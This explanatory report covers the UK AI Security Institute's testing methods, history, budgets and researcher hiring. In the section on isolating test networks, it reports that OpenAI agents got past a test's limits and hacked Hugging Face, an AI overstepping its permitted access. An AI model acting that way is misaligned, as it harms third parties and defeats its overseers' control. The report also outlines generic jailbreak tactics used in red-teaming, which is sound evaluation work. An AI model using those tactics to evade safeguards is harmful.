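# How the UK AI Security Institute built its capacity to test advanced AI models

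## What the Institute is and how it came about

The UK AI Security Institute (the Institute) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models, including some that developers have not yet released to the public. They also research how to make such models safer, and brief ministers and allied governments on what the models can do. The government launched the Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, gave it its current name in February 2025, and moved it in July 2026 from the science ministry to the centre of government, alongside the Prime Minister's office.

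The Institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it the mission of minimising “surprise to the UK and humanity” from rapid advances in AI. This is unusual for a public body because the mission is to gain knowledge, with no commitment that anyone will act on it. It also makes testing the Institute's central job, because testing is how it finds out what a new model can do before others do.

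### What testing a model involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

The simplest evaluation is a question set. Testers write, say, 200 questions on virology or network security, put each one to the model, and mark the answers against a key. The result is a percentage. A score of 70 per cent on 200 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, so another model that scores 73 may be no better. Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but they measure what a model knows, which can be a poor guide to what somebody could do with it. The questions may also have been in the model's training data.

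To find out what a model can do, testers give it a task and the tools to carry it out. To test whether it can break into a company's computer network, for example, they build an isolated imitation of one and connect the model to a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This continues until the model reaches the target (often a secret string of text on the last machine) or uses up its allowance of steps. A failure is much less informative than a success, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or a larger allowance. In its founding paper for the Institute, the UK government called this the “evaluation-capability gap”, meaning that evaluators underestimate what a system can do, and listed work on the gap among the Institute's possible research projects.

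Isolating the test network also matters. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (models that work through a task with tools and little supervision) got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI with questions about the incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

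Testers examine a model's safeguards by trying to get past them. They know or assume that the model could help with something dangerous, and they try to make it do so despite the developer's precautions. They might rephrase a forbidden request, split it into innocent-looking parts, wrap it in a story, or have a program generate thousands of variants. This is called red-teaming, and an attack that works is called a jailbreak. The testers record how many forbidden requests got a useful answer and how much skilled work that took. The government's 2023 plan ranged from automated and manual attacks on complete systems to close study of single safeguard components. It was based on the premise that the safeguards of the day could not stop a determined attacker.

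These numbers mean little to a minister without a comparison, usually with human performance. Testers give human experts the same questions or task and record how often they succeed and how long they take. In a related design, the uplift study, testers randomly split people without expertise into two groups, give one group the model and the other only internet search, and compare what each group achieves. This probably comes closest to measuring whether a model makes it easier for an amateur to do serious harm, which is what a government wants to know. But uplift studies are slow and expensive because they need volunteers, supervision and, for biology, a laboratory.

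According to the founding paper, evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities and might not assure anyone that its safeguards work. A test can show that a model is able to complete an attack, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed under other conditions.

### Why a government would want its own testers

The company that built a model is well placed to run these tests, because its engineers have the model first, can look inside it, and know better than anyone how to get the best performance out of it. But the company also has a commercial interest in the result. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the Institute's predecessor, wrote in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be “marking their own homework”. Two months later the UK government added that most evaluations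 of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and followed no common standard, and that nobody outside them, including governments, could verify the results.

This is a good argument for outside testers but an incomplete one for government testers, since a charity or a consulting firm can be a third party too. Several such organisations already existed in 2023. ARC Evals, a non-profit later renamed METR, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test before release whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a commercial cybersecurity firm, had experience securing heavily targeted organisations. The Taskforce partnered with both, so it clearly didn't think that civil servants had to do everything themselves.

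The main thing private evaluators lack is access to secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, testers need to know what works, and states guard that knowledge closely. The founding paper held that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters for this reason, which is arguably the strongest argument for a state tester. The argument doesn't cover all AI testing, though, since checking whether a chatbot gives biased advice requires no security clearance.

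The government also wanted to understand the technology well enough to make policy on it. A ministry that buys in all its expertise may struggle to tell good advice from bad. The government saw a use for an intermediary too, because competition law and the protection of trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell each other about dangers in their models. A public body could pass on information that the companies could not share directly.

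However, a government is not entirely neutral. Ministers want the economic growth they expect from AI, and the founding paper counted wider adoption among the benefits of the Institute's work. A state tester also depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, just as a charity does, unless a law compels them to cooperate. The Institute's staff have no revenue that depends on a model's release, which gives them the independence that the homework argument calls for. But Britain did not make the other arrangements needed for independence from ministers or from the companies' consent.

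The founding paper described safety as a shared responsibility. Developers would still have to test their own models, and the government would provide an outside check.

### From Taskforce to Institute, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became chair in June, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had only one researcher with frontier AI experience. On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that reflected its concern with risks from the most capable models.

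Hogarth called the Frontier AI Taskforce a start-up inside government, which described its pace better than its legal position. The Taskforce said in the same report that it was functionally part of the department. The department's top civil servant answered for the Taskforce's spending, the usual Treasury controls applied, and Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. The Taskforce's advisory board leaned towards national security from the beginning. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on it with the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

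Sunak said on 26 October 2023 that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute. He launched it on 2 November at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers also accepted the principle of government testing. The Institute took over the Taskforce's work. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do foundational research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

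Keir Starmer's government renamed the Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He tied it to a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

How much did the remit change? Security was nothing new, since the founding paper had put both safety and security in scope. It had also listed four priorities for evaluation. Dual-use capabilities came first, meaning skills that serve peaceful and harmful ends alike, such as chemistry or hacking. The others were the strength of safeguards, the loss of human control over AI systems, and a broad group of societal impacts that took in bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological harm and trust in democratic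 institutions. On its website in mid-2026, the AI Security Institute gave as examples of its research areas:

- cyber misuse and safeguards
- alignment, which concerns whether systems reliably behave as people intend, and control, which concerns how to oversee them if they don't
- autonomy, including whether models can do AI research or copy themselves
- human influence and societal resilience

Loss of control now has three headings instead of one. The societal group has shrunk, and still covers influence on people's views and how society copes as AI spreads, but no longer mentions bias and discrimination. The items listed are only examples, so a missing one doesn't prove that the work has ended. Still, the list fits Kyle's announcement and suggests that the change of name narrowed the Institute's social remit, while the testing of dangerous capabilities went on as before.

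The Institute moved within government in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Science went to the business department, and digital matters to the department for culture and media. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, responsibility for the Institute would “move to the Cabinet Office”, the ministry that coordinates the rest of government. Two days later a government press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gave the destination as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

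The two statements differ less than they seem to, because the new Office contains 10 Downing Street together with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Both of them speak of the move in the future tense. By 23 September the change was visible in practice: it was the Cabinet Office that announced a new vice-chair for the Institute, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). (The Institute's website was slower, and at the end of November its footer still named the old department.)

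The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the abolished department made sense because it had brought related policy areas together. The reorganisation brings the AI Security Institute closer to the Prime Minister, but also places it in the new Office alongside an AI Taskforce (unrelated to the 2023 body) whose job is to use AI for growth and spread it through the public sector. Taskforce staff might not welcome a finding that a model is dangerous.

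### A research body without regulatory powers

The founding paper states that the Institute is not a regulator, and that it therefore does not declare any AI system safe and is not responsible for the decision to release one. A developer can release a model even after the Institute tells it that the model has a serious weakness.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from the Associated Press, describes how the American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. The Institute can run equivalent tests on AI models if developers give it access, and it can publish the results, but it cannot prescribe standards. Parliament is still debating whether this is enough. Onwurah's letter to the minister asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments still sufficed after the Hugging Face incident or whether the government was considering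 statutory requirements.

The Institute does have the attention of people in power. On 30 November 2026 its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quotes from it. The directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, though they were “highly uncertain”, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

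Burnham read that conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day. He also said he would use Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement on AI. He hopes to have it signed at a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The move hasn't stopped the directors from delivering bad news, at least on this occasion, though their letter changed no company's legal duties.

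### The American counterpart and the idea of a testbed

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, evidently to comply with an order replacing the words "artificial intelligence" in federal usage (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (NIST,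 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It is much smaller than the UK Institute. Congress could expand what the US government can do by passing a bill for a testbed, meaning the computers, software, secure environments and staff with which a government tests AI systems. NIST has already built a platform that could form part of one. It uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The timetable for a testbed would depend heavily on funding, which Congress normally provides in two steps. An authorisation permits an agency to run a programme and often names a sum it may spend, but the money itself comes from an appropriation, normally a separate act passed each year. Congress can therefore create a testbed in law without funding it.

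## Funding from the first £100 million to the 2026 budget

A British minister can announce funding long before anyone spends it, and the amount often changes in between. After the announcement, a department plans how much a programme will get in each financial year (1 April to 31 March), which is called an allocation. The department then asks Parliament for the money in an Estimate, and revises the request later in the year in a Supplementary Estimate. After the year ends, it reports what it spent, known as the outturn. Nearly all the well-known figures for the Institute are announcements or allocations, which show what the government was willing to promise. Outturn figures, which show what the Institute cost to run, are much harder to find.

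### The first £100 million

The Foundation Model Taskforce started in 2023 with £100 million for three jobs: testing AI models, finding uses for foundation models in public services, and strengthening Britain's capability in the technology. When the Institute took over the testing that November, the other two jobs stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The £100 million was therefore not the cost of setting up a testing body alone.

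At the Institute's founding, the government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly amount until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show that it still needed the money and subject to later spending reviews. This was a long commitment by British standards, but the 2024–25 amount is hard to establish. A table in DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* compares each research body's budget with its outturn for the year before, and it lists the Institute's 2024–25 outturn as nil. DSIT explains this by saying that the Institute began at the start of 2025–26, but it had existed for 17 months by then. Most likely DSIT gave it a separate budget line in April 2025 and had previously counted its spending under another heading, perhaps the "other programmes" on which the department spent about £624 million in 2024–25. The table therefore gives no baseline for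 checking whether later budgets kept the promise.

DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request reports that the department spent £27.7 million on the two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023–24. This firm figure from the early period covers the summit rather than the Institute, so it should not be added to the Institute's budget or subtracted from the £100 million.

### From £66 million to £60 million a year

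The AI Security Institute's website lists its funding as £66 million per financial year. That figure dates from April 2025, when DSIT (2025) allocated the sum for 2025–26 only. DSIT described it as “continued investment”, which again suggests that the funding had started earlier. DSIT raised the budget to £69 million during that year, without giving a reason, and then set £60 million for 2026–27. The £66 million figure is therefore a fair guide to the Institute's size, but it is not the latest budget for either year.

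The £240 million comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the money at the time as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. On 30 October, DSIT (2025) published its research plans to 2029–30, under which the Institute would get £60 million in each of the four financial years from 2026–27.

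Some press accounts have since confused these figures. Mint, for example, reported that the Institute had £240 million that it “got from the British government in 2025”, as well as an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million is the sum of the annual budgets for the four years starting in April 2026.

According to a footnote in DSIT's plan, the money is "to maintain current operations". In cash terms it was a cut of 13 per cent from the £69 million of 2025–26. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, a fifth less than the Institute's budget that year. DSIT's research budget as a whole was due to grow faster than prices over the same period. The Campaign for Science and Engineering pointed out that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's (ARIA) allocation would more than double, from £184 million to £400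 million. It seems that in 2025 the government wanted to keep the Institute going but had no plans to expand it.

### The additional £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the Institute. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards. The increase equals half of the four-year allocation.

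The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, placed the announcement in the context of security incidents in the preceding months, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused trouble during testing. It also mentioned that on 22 October governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury can hardly have put together a funding package in two days, so the earlier incidents are a more plausible cause than the PHP flaws, which are probably background.

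Over how many years will the Institute get the £120 million? The Treasury attached no period to it, although in the same press release it gave the AI Economics Institute £23 million “over the next three years”. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a review by the trade association for British technology companies, repeated the £120 million after the Budget, also without a period. The possibilities are far apart:

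- Over the three full years left in the Spending Review period (2027–28 to 2029–30), the money would raise the Institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.
- Over two years, it would raise the budget to £120 million a year.
- In a single year, it would produce a budget of £180 million, followed by a drop back to £60 million.

Three years fits best with the existing plan, but that is a guess.

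The sum appears to be new money. techUK, an industry association, counted the Budget's AI security spending as new but described its quantum computing money as repackaged. techUK had also lobbied for a bigger, better-funded Institute in its submission to the Treasury.

The £120 million is part of a security package of more than £415 million. The rest is outside the Institute's budget and consists of £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defence. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Institute's staff may well work with the new bodies.

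### Budgets without an outturn

DSIT's Estimates give the Institute's budgets, but they don't give a usable outturn for any year.

| Financial year | First allocation | Latest budget | Outturn in the Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | no separate figure | no separate figure | nil |
| 2025–26 | £66m | £69m | none given |
| 2026–27 | £60m | £60m, plus any share of the £120m | year still running |
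| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60m a year | £60m a year, plus any share of the £120m | – |

Part of the reason is how Parliament votes money. In the memorandum to its Main Estimate of May 2026, DSIT (2026) placed AI under a broad heading for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors, together with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. Parliament approves a total for the heading. The Institute's £60 million appears only in a later table, which DSIT supplies at the request of the Commons science committee. DSIT warns that the table is not a firm spending commitment. Ministers can also redeploy money during the year when another programme underspends.

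The Institute's budget changed by only £3 million during 2025–26, which suggests a steadier programme than that of the Office for Life Sciences, whose budget fell from £129 million to £22 million in the same year. DSIT passed £43 million of the reduction to the health department and the devolved governments, and moved the rest to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. A steady budget can still go unspent, but the department's total doesn't show whether the Institute's did. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than its Estimate in 2024–25, which is more than ten times the Institute's annual budget, so an underspend at the Institute would be too small to identify in that figure.

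The split between running costs and capital is not much help either in working out how much the Institute spends on salaries and how much on machines. It would give a rough idea in most organisations, but DSIT's capital budget includes research and development, so a researcher's salary can count as capital, just as a supercomputer does. The pay of the UK Space Agency's corporate staff also counted as capital until the agency merged into DSIT in April 2026, and has counted as administration since then. In the same Estimate, DSIT moved £21.5 million of cloud computing from capital to running costs. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), divided the whole department's settlement into £63 billion of capital and £2 billion of day-to-day money, but a similar split for the Institute would not be informative.

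From the Estimates alone, then, a reader cannot tell:

- how much the Institute spent in any year
- whether the Taskforce and the Institute used up the first £100 million
- how the Institute divides its money between staff, computing, contractors and grants

DSIT could clear up at least the first of these quickly. It answered the question about the summit's cost in 18 days.

### Who answers for the money

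Like the rest of DSIT, the Taskforce was subject to normal Treasury rules, and the department's permanent secretary, its top civil servant, was the accounting officer. The Taskforce added in its progress report that everyone it appointed was covered by the department's usual policy on conflicts of interest and by the rules on which jobs officials may take after they leave government. These safeguards mattered because the Taskforce's chair was a technology investor and its researchers came from AI companies.

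The permanent secretary is the department's accounting officer, who is personally accountable to Parliament for public money. If the department spends it unlawfully, improperly or wastefully, the permanent secretary has to explain why and can't pass the question to a minister. DSIT (2026) set out how this works in a July 2026 statement. The Treasury sets limits for each department and reviews them every year. Within these limits, the permanent secretary can commit money that Parliament has voted without asking the Treasury again. Spending beyond them needs the Treasury's consent. The permanent secretary delegates part of this authority to the directors general, who each run a large section of the department, and they delegate it to directors. Projects that will cost £100 million or more over their lifetime also join a list of major projects.

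“Normal Treasury rules” therefore don't mean that a Treasury official signs off every purchase. A testing team can buy computing time or hire a contractor on its director's authority, provided that the sum is within the limit. How much freedom this leaves depends on where the limit lies and on how willing the people further up are to delegate. (The progress report gives much of the credit for the Taskforce's early speed to its civil servants, whose director had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office.)

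DSIT's statement also lists the department's separate public bodies. The list includes ARIA, which therefore has its own board and accounting officer, but not the Institute. Setting up the Taskforce inside the department presumably saved the months it would have taken to create a separate organisation. It also made the spending harder to see, because spending by a part of the core department is combined with the rest of the department's spending.

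Accountability for the Institute's money should move out of DSIT with the Institute after the reorganisation of July 2026, but the budget itself may move later. When responsibility for government cyber security moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, the budget was not transferred until that year's Supplementary Estimate. If the government does the same again, it will transfer the Institute's £60 million in the Supplementary Estimates for 2026–27. Those Estimates should also show whether any of the £120 million falls in the current year.

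### The cost of a technical employee

The Institute has over 100 technical staff. If it had exactly 100, funding of £66 million a year would come to £660,000 per technical employee. The £69 million it had in 2025–26 would come to £690,000, and this year's £60 million to £600,000. The actual figures are lower because the Institute has more than 100 technical staff. With 130, for example, £66 million would come to about £508,000 each.

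This figure is not a salary. Suppose, for illustration, that a technical employee costs £150,000 a year, including pension and employer's taxes. A hundred of them would cost £15 million, less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover policy, operations and strategy staff, outside contractors, computing and research grants.

Grants are the only one of these with any figures. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported a first programme of up to £8.5 million, which ministers announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. The Institute now puts its grant funding at over £15 million, without specifying the years or programmes covered. If it paid out £15 million in a single year, grants would take up a quarter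 of a £60 million budget, and the cost per technical employee would fall from £600,000 to £450,000. Spread over four years, they would take up about 6 per cent of the budget and hardly change the cost per employee. The true share could lie anywhere between the two, but it is probably closer to the lower figure because research grants usually run for more than a year.

There are also reasons to think that £660,000 is too low. The Institute has priority access to the public supercomputers of the AI Research Resource, which DSIT's 2025–26 allocations counted under UK Research and Innovation's budget, separately from the Institute's £66 million. 10 Downing Street's data science team helped the Taskforce get its first computing infrastructure, and intelligence officials advised it on national security. DSIT gets corporate services from a shared government unit, so some of the Institute's overheads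 may also fall on other budgets.

For another government, a reasonable first estimate of the yearly budget is £600,000 to £700,000 per technical employee, if it already has computers and security agencies that its testers can use. It would pay more if it had to build or rent these.

### Four years of money or one

The Institute has now had both one-year and multi-year funding. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) states that the department secured its money for 2025–26 at the Autumn Budget of 2024, before the longer Spending Review was complete. The Institute therefore started that year with a 12-month allocation. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) then set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. Because research counts as capital, the Institute got the longer settlement, which funds it to the end of the decade, as the government had promised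 in 2023.

Four years of funding is a big improvement for an organisation of this kind. A researcher thinking of leaving a company will want to know that the job will still exist in two years. A contract for computing is often cheaper over three years than over one, and a university can't take on a doctoral student with a grant that might stop in March. Developers may also be more willing to negotiate access to their models with a body they expect to deal with again.

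However, the commitment is weaker than it looks. Parliament still votes the money every year. DSIT calls its own four-year figures a guide, and reserves the right to take money away from work that isn't delivering. It also has £21.7 billion tied up in long-term contracts that it cannot cancel, 34 per cent of its allocation up to 2028–29. When a department in that position needs to save, it has to look at programmes that it can still shrink, and a research institute with flexible spending would be one of them. (The Institute's new home may have fewer such contracts, or more.)

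A long settlement can also lock in too small a budget. In 2025 the government fixed the Institute's budget at a level meant to maintain its operations until 2030, but within a year of publishing the plan it decided that this was not enough. With annual budgets it might have noticed sooner, or it might have cut the Institute's funding in a tight year. On balance, the four-year plan seems to have worked well as a minimum that the government could add to when circumstances changed.

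The period covered by the £120 million is not stated, but it affects whom the Institute can hire. The Institute could take on permanent staff if it had £100 million a year until 2030. With £180 million for one year and £60 million after that, it would do better to buy equipment and hire contractors, because it couldn't afford to keep everyone it hired in the first year.

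## Hiring researchers from industry into government

In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that persuading leading AI researchers to join the government was the hardest challenge it had faced. Companies could offer them more money, more prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. The Taskforce also started with almost no researchers. In June 2023 only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join in April.

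### From one researcher to more than 100

The Taskforce's early reports gave its researchers' combined experience but no headcount, and the Institute's later reports replaced the experience figure with a headcount. Apart from the starting point of one researcher, early 2024 is the only time for which both figures are available.

| Date | Technical staff | Combined frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
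| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| 7 September 2023 | not given | over 50 years |
| 30 October 2023 | not given | 150 years |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| 2025–26 | over 100 | not given |

The figures for 2023 come from the Frontier AI Taskforce's two progress reports. Those for the following winter come from the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). The figure for May 2024 comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The last figure comes from DSIT's annual report for the year to 31 March, published in July (DSIT, 2026).

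The number of technical staff rose by 22 in the eight months to February 2024 and by about 70 between May 2024 and March 2026, which is about three a month in both periods. These are net figures, so the Institute must have recruited more people than that to replace those who left. It is a little surprising that the pace hardly changed, because by 2025 the Institute had a reputation, famous researchers and a record of testing, none of which the Taskforce had in its first summer. The budget, rather than the supply of willing people, may have limited growth by 2025.

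Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the Institute aimed to grow to a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. No published figure shows whether it did. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's November 2024 review of the Institute's work, gives no staff number. A passage on the Institute's blog page still gave the number as "over 30" beside posts from February 2026.

The Institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, so it needed about 20 more by December, or nearly three a month, to reach 50, the lower end of its target. At its average pace up to 2026, it would have had a little over 50 by then, but at the slower pace of February to May, about two a month, it would have had roughly 45. It probably came close to the lower end of its target, and may have missed it.

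It is also unclear whom some published staff figures include. Computer Weekly reported in May 2024 that the Institute had just over 30 staff in London, apparently mistaking the number of technical researchers for the total. Two years later, a newspaper profile by Satariano and Mozur put the workforce at about 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. DSIT's figure of over 100 covers only technical staff, so the total, including policy, operations and strategy staff, must be higher, but the Institute doesn't publish it.

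### Years of experience as a measure

Hogarth promised in September 2023 to judge the Taskforce by the total years of frontier AI experience in its research team. The total rose from three years to over 50 in 11 weeks, and to 150 in another seven. The measure was simple enough for a minister to follow, and it suited an organisation whose main weakness was a lack of people who knew how the latest models worked. Hiring 20 recent graduates would have raised the headcount but added little to this total, so the Taskforce had a reason to find people who had trained or tested large models themselves.

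Total years of frontier experience is an imperfect measure of testing capacity, though. The progress reports don't define frontier experience. In early 2024, the 23 researchers had a total of 168 years, or about seven each, although GPT-3, the model that began the current generation of large language models, appeared only in 2020. The total therefore probably includes years of more general machine learning research. The reports also don't explain how they count part-timers. If the Taskforce counted all the years of a professor who came in one day a week, that professor added as much to the total as a full-time researcher with the same career.

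More importantly, the measure leaves out most of the other skills that testing requires. A microbiologist who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, or an engineer who builds secure networks, may have no experience of frontier AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the Institute's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, many of whom would have added little or nothing to Hogarth's total. The Taskforce knew it needed such people, since it advertised for a senior software engineer in October 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the job was to build tools where off-the-shelf software was missing or not good enough.

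The total then rose by only 18 years between November 2023 and January 2024, after rising by 100 in the seven weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Hogarth did not directly explain the slowdown, but he described the months after the summit as a time to consolidate the team around a core research and engineering programme. He also announced that two early researchers were leaving. David Krueger, a Cambridge assistant professor who had helped set up the research programme, was returning to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined in October to work on social harms, was leaving partly to continue her other projects, but would find other ways to collaborate with the Institute.

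If Krueger and Chowdhury had each brought ten years of experience, their departures would have removed 20 years from the total. If about 20 colleagues stayed for the whole quarter, they would have added five years between them. Without any recruits, the total would then have fallen from 150 to 135, so recruits must have brought 33 years for it to reach 168. At seven years each, that is four or five people. On these assumptions, recruitment slowed sharply after the summit but did not stop, and the departures offset more than half of the experience it added. If the Institute still counted Krueger and Chowdhury in January, however, the recruits brought only 13 years, and recruitment slowed even more. Some of the slowdown was perhaps inevitable, because people who had agreed to help before a summit had less reason to start in December.

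By May 2024 the Institute had stopped publishing the figure. Its later reviews instead reported how many models it had tested. This is a better measure because it describes work done, but it doesn't show how well the Institute tested each model.

### A civil service salary with an allowance on top

The Taskforce admitted in its second report that it couldn't compete on pay, but the government found a way to pay researchers more than civil servants normally earn. The Institute's job adverts divide the salary into a base salary tied to a grade and a technical allowance, which staff receive as part of their monthly pay. The scale below is from the Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert with a closing date of 30 September 2026. The last column shows the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97 per cent of base salary and is not included in the total.

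| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

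The allowance adds 63 to 88 per cent to the base salary at level 3 and 94 per cent at level 7. Other digital specialists in the civil service also get higher pay under a common framework for digital, data and technology jobs. The Institute advertised the role as outside that framework, saying it requires deep technical expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI architectures.

The allowance lets the government pay a market supplement to a small group without changing the pay scale for everyone else in the same grade. It also saves money on pensions. If the full £145,000 at level 7 were base salary, the pension contribution would be about £42,000, almost twice the actual figure.

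The total salaries have stayed the same for some time. *Research Engineer*, an advert for the Institute's control team from about April 2025, offered the same totals at levels 5, 6 and 7 as in September 2026, but with lower base salaries and higher allowances. At level 7, the base rose from £68,770 to £74,605 over that period, and the allowance fell by the same £5,835. An older Institute advert for software engineers shows the same pattern at level 4. Civil service pay rises have therefore replaced part of the allowance instead of increasing total pay. Staff gained a little in pension contributions (about £1,700 a year at level 7), but inflation reduced the value of the advertised salaries while AI companies' revenues were growing very quickly.

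Wallich, a former adviser at the Institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures in the British civil service can also frustrate staff. This follows fairly directly from the pay table, because a good researcher at the top of level 4 who wants a large rise has to move up a level, whereas in a company they could negotiate.

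### What drew people besides money

The second progress report claimed that the Taskforce could “compete on mission” despite the pay problem. This claim had some substance. No other G7 government had a team that could evaluate frontier models, so anyone who wanted to do this work for a state had to join the UK's. A researcher at the AI Security Institute could also test unreleased models from several rival companies, while a researcher at OpenAI would normally see only OpenAI's. The Institute's careers page advertises this access, along with ample computing power, freedom from product pressure and the chance to publish.

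Hogarth's background as a technology investor also helped, because he already knew people in the industry and could approach them as an equal. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area in autumn 2023, he wrote that AI researchers there had been telling their contacts to join the Taskforce, and that others had used their standing with company leaders to promote its work.

The senior recruits made the job more attractive to others. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer in May 2024. When Hogarth and Rajkumar began approaching researchers in July 2023, one potential recruit told them they might hire some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was known for his work on debate, a method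 in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their answers. He joined as a research director in February 2024. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, joined at the same time to lead the research on societal impacts. Hogarth immediately invited readers who wanted to work with them to apply.

It's hard to prove that anyone joined because of Irving, and net hiring in the three months after his appointment was, if anything, slower than average. But the doubtful recruit's remark shows how researchers judged the Taskforce. Many would have assumed that a ministry could not do serious technical work, and a well-known scientist's decision to leave DeepMind for the Taskforce was good evidence against that.

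The academics could keep their university posts. Yarin Gal remained an associate professor at Oxford when he became the Taskforce's research director in 2023, and Summerfield still leads a laboratory there. This arrangement makes senior academics easier to recruit, because they can continue their university careers and the government needs only part of their time. But a part-time director has less time to manage a growing team.

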